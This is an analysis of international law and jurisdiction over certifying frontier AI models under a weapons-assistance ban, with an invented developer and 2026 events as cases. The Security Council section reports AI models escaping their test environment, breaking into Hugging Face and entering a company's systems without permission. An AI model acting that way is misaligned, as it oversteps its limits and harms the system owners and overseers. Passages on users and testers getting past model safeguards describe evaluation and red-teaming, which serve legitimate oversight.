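# Which State Certifies an AI Model Built, Hosted and Sold in Several Countries

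## What is certified and why several states have a claim

In AI model certification, an authority formally declares that an AI model, or the company behind it, meets a set requirement. No binding international certificate for AI models appears to exist yet. States would need one if they agreed on a weapons-assistance ban, which would prohibit AI models from giving meaningful help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or with serious cyberattacks. The ban would mainly affect frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. The AI industry's supply and product networks span many countries, as *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes, so it is not obvious which state should certify these models.

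Tallis, an invented developer, is incorporated in State A, where its managers and researchers work. It trained its newest model on computers in State B and runs the model from data centers in State C for customers who live in State D. A is the home state, B the training state, C the hosting state and D a market state (a successful product has many). Lawyers call each of these ties a connecting factor, meaning a fact that links a company or product to a state and gives that state a claim to regulate it.

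### What each state can see and stop

While Tallis trains the model, the computing hardware is in State B. Officials there can enter the building, count the chips and order the operator to shut the machines down, but they will learn much less from the hardware about what the model will be able to do. The people, plans and early test results are in State A, which can order its own company to hand over records. States C and D have nothing to inspect yet. There is no finished model to certify, but an authority could already examine Tallis's security. It would have reason to do so, because Trager and colleagues warn that determined state actors can steal trained models.

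Next, only Tallis's own staff use the model for a time. State D cannot see this, and State C sees at most that some servers are busy. Yet a model that can break into computer networks can do so before it has any customers. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking every frontier company to take in independent evaluators. The signatories want those evaluators to examine the models, any serious incidents, and the company's training, deployment and safeguard practices. The proposal is addressed to companies and gives no government a right of entry. At Tallis, the evaluators would do much of their work in State A.

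In 2026 the US government, as home state, intervened repeatedly at the release stage. In June it asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time Washington had made such a request of an American AI company before a launch. Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, says the government had already placed an export control order on Anthropic, which responded by pulling its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. State A's power over Tallis would therefore continue after launch. State D can forbid Tallis to offer the model to people in D, but this does nothing for people elsewhere.

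Once the service is running, State C can order the servers shut down because they are in its territory. The more easily Tallis can leave, the weaker that power is. Running a model takes far less computing power than building one, as Trager and colleagues note, so moving the service to another country would be much easier than repeating the training.

Tallis will also update its model after release, and customers will build on it. Trager and colleagues point out that systems built on top of a large existing model can transform its capabilities, and conclude that those systems need regulation too. If a firm in State D gives the model new tools and extra training in finding software flaws, D may be the only state able to notice. If Tallis lets anyone download the trained parameters (an open-weight model), none of the four states can recall the copies. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin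 to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the pre-release security review that the US government was finalizing in August 2026 was to exclude such models and cover only "closed" ones, which their developers keep under tight control.

### Evaluation, certificate, license, market approval

Public discussion often treats these four as the same thing. An evaluation produces evidence by testing what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons. Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, reports that all of them were fixed before release. The testing was useful, but nobody declared GPT-5 compliant with anything, because there was no agreed requirement to assess it against.

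A certificate needs a requirement and an authority willing to take responsibility for a verdict on whether the model meets it. Under a weapons-assistance ban, somebody would have to decide what counts as "meaningful" help and how often a determined user may get past the safeguards before the model fails certification. Reasonable testers could disagree about the same results.

A license permits an activity, such as training or running a model, that would be unlawful without it. Market approval is a narrower permission to offer a product in one territory. Either can be granted with or without a certificate. For example, State D could approve any model that State A has certified, while State A could license Tallis based on test results alone.

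A home state with enough influence can evidently delay a model without using a certificate or license. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary process in which AI companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* recounts that the order included a promise not to turn the process into a "licensing regime". Later that month OpenAI executives said that no such framework existed yet, even as the company was holding its model back at the government's request. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the government was also approving the list of organizations with early access. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

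### What the certificate would cover

The most obvious thing to certify is the model. The authority tests a particular version and vouches for it, but the certificate goes out of date when Tallis updates the model or a customer retrains it.

An authority could instead certify the developer's procedures, such as how Tallis tests for dangerous abilities, who can delay a launch and what happens after an incident. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, reviewed the programs and proposals of the time and found that they focused on certifying systems, individuals and organizations and neglected management processes. Because the technology keeps changing, they advised program designers to emphasize governance criteria that will stay useful and to revise the technical criteria over time. They also named two common ways for certification to fail. A company may display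 the symbol without adopting the practices it stands for, or the program may not achieve its stated goals. The second failure looks serious for a weapons ban, because Tallis could follow every procedure faithfully and still ship a model that coaches someone through growing a pathogen.

A certificate could also cover a state's system of oversight, as Trager and colleagues propose. An international body would then vouch for State A's regulator and leave Tallis to that regulator.

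Which state can certify depends partly on what is being certified. Tallis can give an authority anywhere in the world access to the model for testing. A review of the company's procedures requires interviews, internal records and time in its offices, and most of that is in State A. If the certificate covers State A's own oversight, State A cannot credibly issue it.

The state responsible for a certificate need not run the tests itself. Trager and colleagues report that in forestry, more than forty organizations certify firms against Forest Stewardship Council standards, and a single accreditation body checks the certifiers. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) suggest a similar system for Britain, in which the national accreditation service would accredit private firms that test AI.

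### The legal grounds for a claim

In international law, jurisdiction means a state's lawful power to make rules and enforce them. No general treaty covers it. The law is custom, built from what states do and what other states tolerate. Oxman (2007) says in *Jurisdiction of States* that a state must be able to show a sufficient link between itself and whatever it wants to regulate. Three kinds of link matter most for Tallis.

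A state has jurisdiction over people, property and activities within its territory. This covers the training computers in State B, the servers in State C and the sales in State D. Governments of large markets have relied heavily on sales as a basis for regulation. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* describes how the European Union and the United States use the import of a product or the supply of a service as a territorial "hook" for regulating business conducted mostly elsewhere. For example, the EU made compliance with its data protection rules a condition of access to its market, and American technology companies changed their practices worldwide. Some governments have protested against such measures, though fewer than one might expect.

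**Nationality.** A state may regulate its nationals wherever they act, and companies count as nationals, but it can be difficult to decide which state a company belongs to. Oxman explains that many common law countries look to the place of incorporation and many civil law countries to the company's seat, while for some purposes states look to who controls it. Tallis is incorporated, seated and controlled in State A, so all three tests give the same result. If a parent company in a fifth state bought Tallis, that state might claim it as well, much as the United States applies its sanctions rules to foreign subsidiaries of American firms. Ryngaert notes that the United States has kept this practice despite objections from other governments.

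**Effects.** A state may also act against conduct abroad that does harm at home. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice accepted that Turkey could try a French officer for the consequences of a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. The harm in that case was physical. Oxman observes that most of the controversy since has concerned economic effects, and that the same problem arises for speech and information, which can reach every country at once. If someone used Tallis's model to make a pathogen and released it in State D, D's claim would resemble Turkey's. D's claim is weaker if people there can only reach the model over the internet. Ryngaert considers it problematic for a state to apply its criminal law to online content that its residents can open but that nobody aimed at them. A French court went further in 2000,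 when it ordered Yahoo, an American company with its servers in the United States, to take steps to prevent the sale of Nazi merchandise through its auction service.

For weapons, a state may also base its claim on the protective principle, which allows it to make rules about foreign acts that threaten its security even if no direct harm has reached its territory. The limits of this principle are uncertain because states define their own security.

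According to Ryngaert, these grounds have no formal ranking, although Oxman records an argument that the state where the conduct takes place should generally come first. All four of Tallis's states can therefore have a valid claim at once. Oxman sees three solutions: narrow the grounds so that fewer claims overlap, agree on the substance of the rules, or develop principles of priority and restraint between states. A shared ban on weapons assistance would provide much of the agreement on substance. Piracy offers some encouragement, since overlapping claims cause little trouble when every state condemns the act and defines it in the same way. But in the case of piracy, nobody has to certify in advance that a ship is unlikely to commit it.

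### Making a rule and enforcing it

A state can have a valid claim to make a rule without having the right to enforce it abroad. Oxman states that one state may not send its agents to perform a governmental act in another's territory without consent, and Ryngaert warns that a law with foreign reach may go unenforced if other states don't cooperate. State D can pass a statute requiring every AI model in the world to hold D's certificate. It can then fine Tallis's local office, seize assets in D or have the service blocked there. It cannot send inspectors into the data center in State C or search the company's offices in State A. Several states have also passed blocking statutes that forbid their nationals to cooperate in enforcing foreign laws. If certification depends on inspecting the company, the certifying state needs either the relevant facilities to be in its own territory or the consent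 of the state where they are.

### The institutes that exist now

So far, governments have built bodies that test AI models. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI site, counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or a similar body, including the EU, India and Singapore. CEPA's list is longer because it adds Germany, Brazil, Israel and China to the founders of the international network. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

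The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, describes the group's purpose as building shared scientific understanding and internationally recognized ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. The members run joint tests and have completed a first guide to good practice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presented after a meeting in Seoul.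 The guide advises evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities, but it does not set a pass mark.

Britain's institute is the most prominent of these bodies and has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, by CEPA's count, but it has no legal power to make a company hand one over. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that it relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. A senior official cited the companies' nationality as the reason ("Because they're American companies"), as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The administration dropped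 the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This reversal restored British access after a 17-day interruption.

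## What weapons treaties require of each state

Weapons treaties require a state to regulate some of the people and places that the grounds of jurisdiction only permit it to regulate. The main texts are the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004. None mentions AI, but their drafters faced a similar problem, because a weapons maker can design a weapon in one country, buy parts in a second and attack a third.

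### The Chemical Weapons Convention, clause by clause

Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may not develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids. According to the OPCW, which oversees the convention, Article VII(1) requires each state to pass laws that stop individuals and companies from doing anything the convention prohibits. Because Article I prohibits assistance, those laws must also cover anyone who helps with a prohibited activity.

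Under subparagraph (a), a state must use criminal law to prohibit "natural and legal persons", meaning humans and bodies such as companies, from doing what the state itself may not do. The duty applies anywhere on the state's territory and in other places under its jurisdiction, such as ships that fly its flag, regardless of the person's nationality. In the data center in State B, it covers a visiting foreign engineer as well as the foreign company that owns the building.

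Subparagraph (b) requires a state to "not permit" a prohibited activity anywhere under its control. Control is a question of fact, so the clause extends to land a state occupies or a base it runs abroad. If State A's army ran Tallis's model on servers at a base in State C, State A would have duties there even though the land belongs to C. The word "permit" limits the duty, because a state can hardly permit something it has no means of knowing about.

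Subparagraph (c) requires the state to extend its criminal law to prohibited acts that its nationals commit anywhere, but it covers only "natural persons". Subparagraph (a) also covers legal persons, so the omission looks deliberate. State A must be able to prosecute one of its citizens who helps a weapons maker while working in State C, but it has no duty under this clause to prosecute Tallis itself for the same act.

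The gap is narrower in practice because Tallis's managers make their decisions in State A, where subparagraph (a) covers the company. But if Tallis set up a subsidiary in State C and let it decide how strict the safeguards should be, State A's duty would extend only to any State A citizens on the subsidiary's staff.

A state can do more than the convention requires. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies abroad to British nationals and to companies incorporated in Britain. A weapons-assistance ban could add legal persons to the nationality clause, and the British statute suggests that governments could accept this.

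### The Biological Weapons Convention

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each state to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of biological weapons within its territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere". The duty to prevent goes further than the duty to prohibit, because a state could ban these weapons by law and still do nothing to stop a laboratory it knew was making them.

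Article IV is otherwise less detailed and does not mention criminal law, companies or nationals abroad. A lawyer could read "under its jurisdiction" broadly, as requiring State A to control a company incorporated there wherever it operates, or narrowly, as referring only to places. At review conferences, the parties have called on one another to extend their laws to nationals abroad where their constitutions allow it, but those declarations do not amend the treaty.

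The treatment of assistance matters more for AI. Article IV does not list assistance, and Article III bans it only when given to "any State, group of States or international organizations", which leaves out a person working alone in a rented laboratory. State D would still have to prevent that person from developing a weapon on its territory. But if Tallis's model coached the person from servers in State C, neither A nor C would clearly have a duty under the convention to stop the coaching. This gap affects one of the cases that worry governments most, an amateur taught by an AI model.

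The convention also has no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating a verification protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

### Resolution 1540

The Security Council passed Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, including those that never joined the two conventions. It concerns "non-State actors", meaning any individual or entity acting without a state's lawful authority. States must not give them any form of support in seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against making or acquiring such weapons, and against assisting or financing those who try.

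The resolution closes much of the gap in the biological convention by covering help to a lone individual. It requires each state to forbid the conduct to "any non-State actor" but does not specify territory or nationality, so each state decides how far abroad an appropriate law should extend. State A could defensibly apply its law to Tallis's foreign subsidiaries or stop at the border.

The resolution also requires states to regulate the export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export of weapons-related materials, along with services such as financing and transport, and to check who the end user is. "Related materials" include technology only if a multilateral arrangement or a national control list already covers it. State A therefore need not control exports of Tallis's model unless an arrangement or list covers such models.

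A single answer might qualify even if the model does not. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports treats sending listed technology electronically to a recipient outside the EU as an export. Under a similar rule, State C could treat an answer containing listed technical data as an export from C to D. Nobody could license answers one at a time, so the control would have to apply to the whole service. Export lists also generally exempt public information, and a model may do much of its damage by selecting public information and correcting a beginner's mistakes.

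None of the three texts covers cyberattacks. The nearest equivalent is the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which requires its parties to punish people who intentionally supply programs designed or adapted primarily for hacking. A general-purpose model does not fit that description, so a weapons-assistance ban would need new language to cover cyberattacks.

### Which states would be in breach

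Suppose a customer in State D gets past Tallis's safeguards, obtains instructions from the model and makes a nerve agent. The customer has committed a crime, but perhaps no state has broken the chemical convention. International law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as the conduct of its government. The exceptions, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, include companies that exercise governmental authority or act on a state's instructions or under its control. Tallis does none of these, so each state is responsible only for its own failures.

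| State | What happened there | When the state would be in breach |
|---|---|---|
| A (home) | Tallis's managers tested the model and decided to release it | It had no law against such help, or officials knew that the safeguards failed and let the release go ahead |
| B (training) | Training ended before the customer asked anything | It had no such law; a further breach is unlikely unless officials knew that Tallis was training the model for weapons work |
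| C (hosting) | Servers produced the answer | It had no such law, or officials knew that the service was giving weapons help and left it running |
| D (market) | The customer made the agent | It had no law against making chemical weapons, or police ignored clear signs of the work |

A state that lacks the required law is in breach even if no one builds a weapon, and such breaches have been common. By July 31, 2020, 23 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, 119 states, or 62 percent of the parties, had fully enacted the initial measures, and another 39 had enacted them in part (OPCW, 2021). Some of the remaining states may have caught up since, but a ban that depends on national statutes is likely to face long delays.

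How hard a state must try to prevent something is less certain. The most useful guidance comes from the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2007 on Serbia's duty to prevent genocide in Bosnia. The court held that a state must use the means reasonably available to it but does not have to succeed. The duty begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, and it grows with the state's capacity to influence the people involved. The judges confined their reasoning to the Genocide Convention. If the same standard applied to the duty to "prevent" in the biological convention, State A would carry the most responsibility, because it has the best access to Tallis's test results and the most influence over Tallis's managers.

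This standard can favor governments that don't test models. A government whose own institute has tested the model knows its weaknesses and may be in breach if it does nothing, while one that never tested it can plead ignorance unless a court decides that it should have known. A ban could remove that advantage by requiring governments to test.

### Whether an answer counts as assistance

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans assisting prohibited activities "in any way", which is broad enough to include giving instructions. It is harder to say who gives the assistance when the instructions come from a model. A model is not a legal person and cannot commit an offense, so it could be Tallis, its employees or the company that runs the servers.

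Criminal liability usually depends on what the helper knew. The US statute on chemical weapons punishes those who "knowingly" assist. An engineer who switches off the safeguards for a customer she knows to be making nerve agent has plainly assisted. The case against Tallis as a company is less clear, because it knows that some users will try to misuse the model but doesn't know about this customer. If its own tests had shown that ordinary users could easily extract weapons instructions and it released the model anyway, a prosecutor might argue that it was willfully blind. The charge would be difficult to sustain if the safeguards had held up in testing and one ingenious customer beat them. A server company that cannot read its clients' traffic is the least likely to be charged.

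Tallis's liability may also differ from one state to the next, because each state writes its own offense. OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) offers sample provisions as illustrations and expressly not as a model law. If State A required proof of intent and State C accepted recklessness, Tallis might be guilty only in State C over the same answer.

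A certificate is an official act of the state that issues it, so issuing one could itself count as assistance. If State A's officials certified a model that they knew would help weapons makers, State D could argue that State A had itself assisted "in any way". Careless certification would look more like a failure to prevent. In both cases, the certifying state takes on a legal risk that the other three avoid, which may be one reason for governments to prefer testing models to certifying them.

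A ban could avoid most of these difficulties by forbidding developers to offer any model that gives meaningful help with weapons in agreed tests, rather than relying on the criminal-law concept of assistance. Any dispute would then be about what Tallis's model did in testing, and nobody would need to prove what Tallis knew about a stranger in State D.

### Copying the overlapping design

The advantage of copying the chemical convention is that states would not have to agree on a single regulator for Tallis. Each state would forbid help with weapons on its territory, stop it in places under its control and apply the ban to its nationals abroad, including companies. If Tallis moved its servers from State C to a country with no AI law, State A would still have to control the managers and State D the sales. The overlap also gives some protection when states are slow to legislate, as many parties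 to the chemical convention have been. It makes prosecution easier too, since more than one state can bring charges and Article VII(2) obliges the others to provide legal assistance.

The objection is that checking a model takes far more work than banning something. A parliament can quickly copy a neighbor's criminal statute, but a government needs specialists, time and access to the model to find out whether Tallis's safeguards hold. When four states share the same duty, each has a reason to skip the work and assume that another has done it. State C sees the model on sale in D and concludes that somebody there approved it, while D assumes that A tested it because the company is based there. All four may have excellent laws against helping people build weapons even though nobody has tested the model.

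In the genocide ruling, the court refused to let a state excuse itself by showing that its own efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. This is a partial answer, because a court would reject the excuse only years after the harm.

Checking under Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention does not depend on overlap between states' jurisdictions. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that each state must ensure that people use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes within its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Under the OPCW checklist for legislators, the state licenses facilities that make the most tightly restricted chemicals, declares other plants, and requires people and companies to report to its National Authority. International inspectors can then visit. Because each factory is in one place,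 there is normally one state that must know about it.

Governments drafting an AI ban would do well to copy both the chemical weapons treaty's overlapping prohibitions and its practice of naming one state for each check. Because Tallis's model is spread across several countries, they would have to decide which state to name, a decision the chemical negotiators could mostly avoid.

### The Security Council meeting of September 23, 2026

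France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, called a meeting on AI and international security. It was the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two days earlier, several national leaders had issued a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

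Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, gave his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). That summer, OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude models had entered a company's systems without permission. Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every such incident. The Center on International Cooperation reports that France also argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it spreads expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

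Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council to begin with narrow agreements, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (Stanciuc, 2026). *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he wanted agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do and check that others keep their commitments. Common testing standards would cover misuse and loss of control, and governments would be notified of AI incidents that matter for global security.

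A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would, on its own, add little to what states have already promised. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing them by any method, so a state that used AI to design one would already be in breach. Verification would be new, and so would a clear duty to stop AI models from helping individuals make these weapons.

Other speakers also focused on standards and disclosure. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks, Xinhua reports, while Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for licensing of frontier AI.

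Governments were divided. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband wanted a single set of global standards and promised to pursue them when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology and warned against dividing the world into technological blocs.

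The meeting was a briefing and bound nobody. The Council could in principle impose a weapons-assistance ban on all UN members without a treaty, as it did in 2004 with Resolution 1540. That would take nine of its fifteen votes and no veto, and either the United States or China could veto it. A resolution modeled on 1540 would leave the lawmaking to national governments and need only a committee to follow their progress, so Washington might object to it less than to a new agency. Like 1540, though, it would not specify which state must check what. Amodei's verification proposal, as Xinhua reports it, also does not specify whether State D could test Tallis's model itself or would have to take State A's word.

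## Certification by the developer's home state

Amodei's proposal left open whether State D would have to accept State A's assessment of Tallis's model. Under a home-state rule, State A would test the model, issue the certificate and take responsibility for it, and other states, including State D, would have to accept the result. The United States twice decided in 2026 who outside the country could use or test American models, and those decisions give some idea of how a home state might behave.

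### Where a company's home is

Incorporation is the easiest test to apply, because an official can look the company up in a register. But registering a company is cheap, and a company can have its legal address in a country where none of its employees has ever worked.

The place of management, usually called the headquarters, is where the people who run a company make decisions. Tax authorities have argued with companies about this for decades, because directors can fly to a convenient country a few times a year and sign what their managers decided elsewhere. For a weapons-assistance ban, it would make more sense to ignore the board meetings and look at the usual workplace of the people who can approve a training run, who see the results of dangerous-capability tests and who can stop a release.

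To find who has ultimate control, an official traces ownership upward to a person, company or government that nobody else controls. This prevents a developer from hiding behind a local subsidiary, but the home state may then have nothing to inspect. If an investment fund in a fifth country bought most of Tallis's shares, that country would become the home state even if nobody there had seen the model.

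For OpenAI and Anthropic, all three tests point to the United States. Google DeepMind is harder to place. It grew out of a company founded in London in 2010, and its chief executive is still based there, but Google has owned it since 2014. Google's parent, Alphabet, is incorporated in Delaware and run from California, so ultimate control is American. Britain has a good claim based on management, but it is open to argument because many of the people who build Google's models work in California.

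Manus, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), became the subject of a real dispute. In spring 2025 the company was domiciled in the Cayman Islands but was "otherwise a Chinese company", according to an Axios report cited in TechRepublic's *China Shuts Down Meta's $2.5B Bid for AI Startup Manus*. That July it announced that it had moved its office from Beijing to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it was buying Manus and would close the company's Chinese operations, according to Fortune (2026). The company Meta was buying, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., was based in Singapore, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). So Manus was managed from Singapore and would ultimately be controlled from the United States through Meta.

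On April 27, 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission nevertheless prohibited the purchase and told the parties to unwind it. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under investment review rules that took effect in 2021. Chinese officials had pointed out that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* notes that the published decision did not specify which entities, staff or technologies made up the "Manus project" it covered. Even the lawyers who wrote about the case disagreed about how to classify Manus. Zhou calls it a Chinese company, while Withers calls it Singapore-based.

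By June, early investors including Tencent were planning to buy Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August, Manus announced that it would operate independently again, as CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported. Its parent then raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

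China was applying investment law, and nobody was certifying a model. Still, if a treaty had assigned certification to "the home state" without defining the term, the Cayman Islands, Singapore, the United States and China could each have claimed Manus at some point within about a year. China's claim rested on where the technology and the people came from, which is a fourth test. The incorporation test would at first have assigned certification to the Cayman Islands, which have fewer than 100,000 people. The place of management is probably the best test, because the argument for home-state certification depends on the certifier being near the developer's people and records.

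### Access to the company, and relocation

The first of the argument's three premises is that the home state has access to what a certifier needs to see. An inspector in State A can interview the engineer who wrote a worrying test report, while an inspector in State D may never learn that the report exists.

The premise matters more if the law regulates companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recommend regulating companies in the United States. Their main example of regulating models is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That year OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller version of its o1 model, which improved its answers by spending longer on each question. o1-mini almost certainly fell below the California threshold,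 yet it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics.

Training compute is also hard to count. A regulator must decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. If State A and State D decided these questions differently, the same model could need a certificate in one but not the other.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to any developer whose annual spending on AI research, or on computing, passes a set amount. They expect the United States to have only five to ten frontier developers. The rules could then cover how a company protects its algorithmic secrets and whether it watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems, neither of which can be learned by testing a finished model. They are writing about American law and don't discuss which country should regulate a multinational. But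 under their approach most of the evidence would be in the company's accounts, procedures and offices, which favors the home state. Any spending threshold would have to count the whole corporate group. Otherwise Tallis could keep each subsidiary under the limit by dividing its research among them.

The home state has access only while the company stays, however. Shipowners have long registered vessels in states with undemanding rules, a practice known as flags of convenience. Manus moved its office out of Beijing within months of becoming famous. A large developer would find moving harder, since it would have to relocate thousands of employees and their families, and some of the best would refuse. It could move gradually, though, by opening a second research office abroad and promoting people there until most of the important decisions were made there. If Tallis employs a great many people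 in State A, just hinting that it might move could make A's inspectors more lenient.

China's intervention shows that a government can sometimes stop a company from leaving, but few states could have forced Meta to give up a purchase of more than $2 billion. A treaty could instead keep Tallis under State A's supervision until the new home state had inspected the company and accepted responsibility for it. If no state did so by a fixed date, the old certificate would lapse. Tallis could still move to a state with no inspectors, but it would gain less by doing so.

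### The power to compel, and national favoritism

As the home state, State A can also search Tallis's offices and prosecute managers who lie to inspectors. These powers are an advantage in a weapons ban, because Tallis may not want to show anyone the most important evidence.

A government with the power to compel a developer may choose not to use it. Tallis pays taxes in State A, employs its citizens and may supply its army. If A's testers find that the model gives serious help with nerve agents, A could lose its most valuable company. A's intelligence services might also want to keep using a hacking ability that the ban requires Tallis to remove. Officials in State D would have reason to wonder whether a certificate from State A reflected the test results or A's interests.

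Governments can also be biased against their own companies. A president who dislikes Tallis's founders could use a certification office to punish them, and customers in State D would lose the model over a quarrel they had no part in.

### One certifier, and the quality of its tests

With a single certifier, Tallis would not have to give its unreleased model to a dozen governments and answer the same questions each time. Skilled testers are scarce, and every extra team with deep access creates another opportunity for someone to steal the model.

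If every state relied on the home state's certificate, a flaw that the home state missed would go undetected everywhere. Suppose the home state has a one in five chance of missing a dangerous flaw. A second, equally good tester working independently would reduce the chance that both miss it to one in 25. The real improvement would be smaller, since testers read the same research and tend to try the same attacks, but it would still matter when the flaw concerns biological weapons.

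Several testers can also miss the same weakness. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that before the launch it worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations to attack Fable's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. Amazon researchers still found a way around one of the safeguards. Anthropic and its home state, the United States, then disagreed about how serious this was.

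### The voluntary vetting order

Ten days before the dispute began, the United States adopted what looked like the start of a home-state system. The White House's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to work with officials on choosing those partners.

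Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but points to the substantial machinery it created. By July, officials were approving the partner lists themselves through a program that The Next Web calls Gold Eagle.

The order would need a good deal added before it could support a weapons-assistance ban. Its tests cover hacking but not biological or chemical weapons. Designating a model as "covered" means that it is powerful enough to need attention, but the order sets no standard that a covered model must meet. State D could not check the results, because the benchmarks are classified. The order also lists "our global AI dominance" among the goals of American policy, which would not reassure a foreign government asked to trust an American verdict.

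### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and, read literally, most of the staff of the British institute that had helped test Fable. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, ABC News, 2026).

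The two sides gave very different accounts of the reason. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon workable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing (Rozenshtein, 2026). A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor, known flaws.

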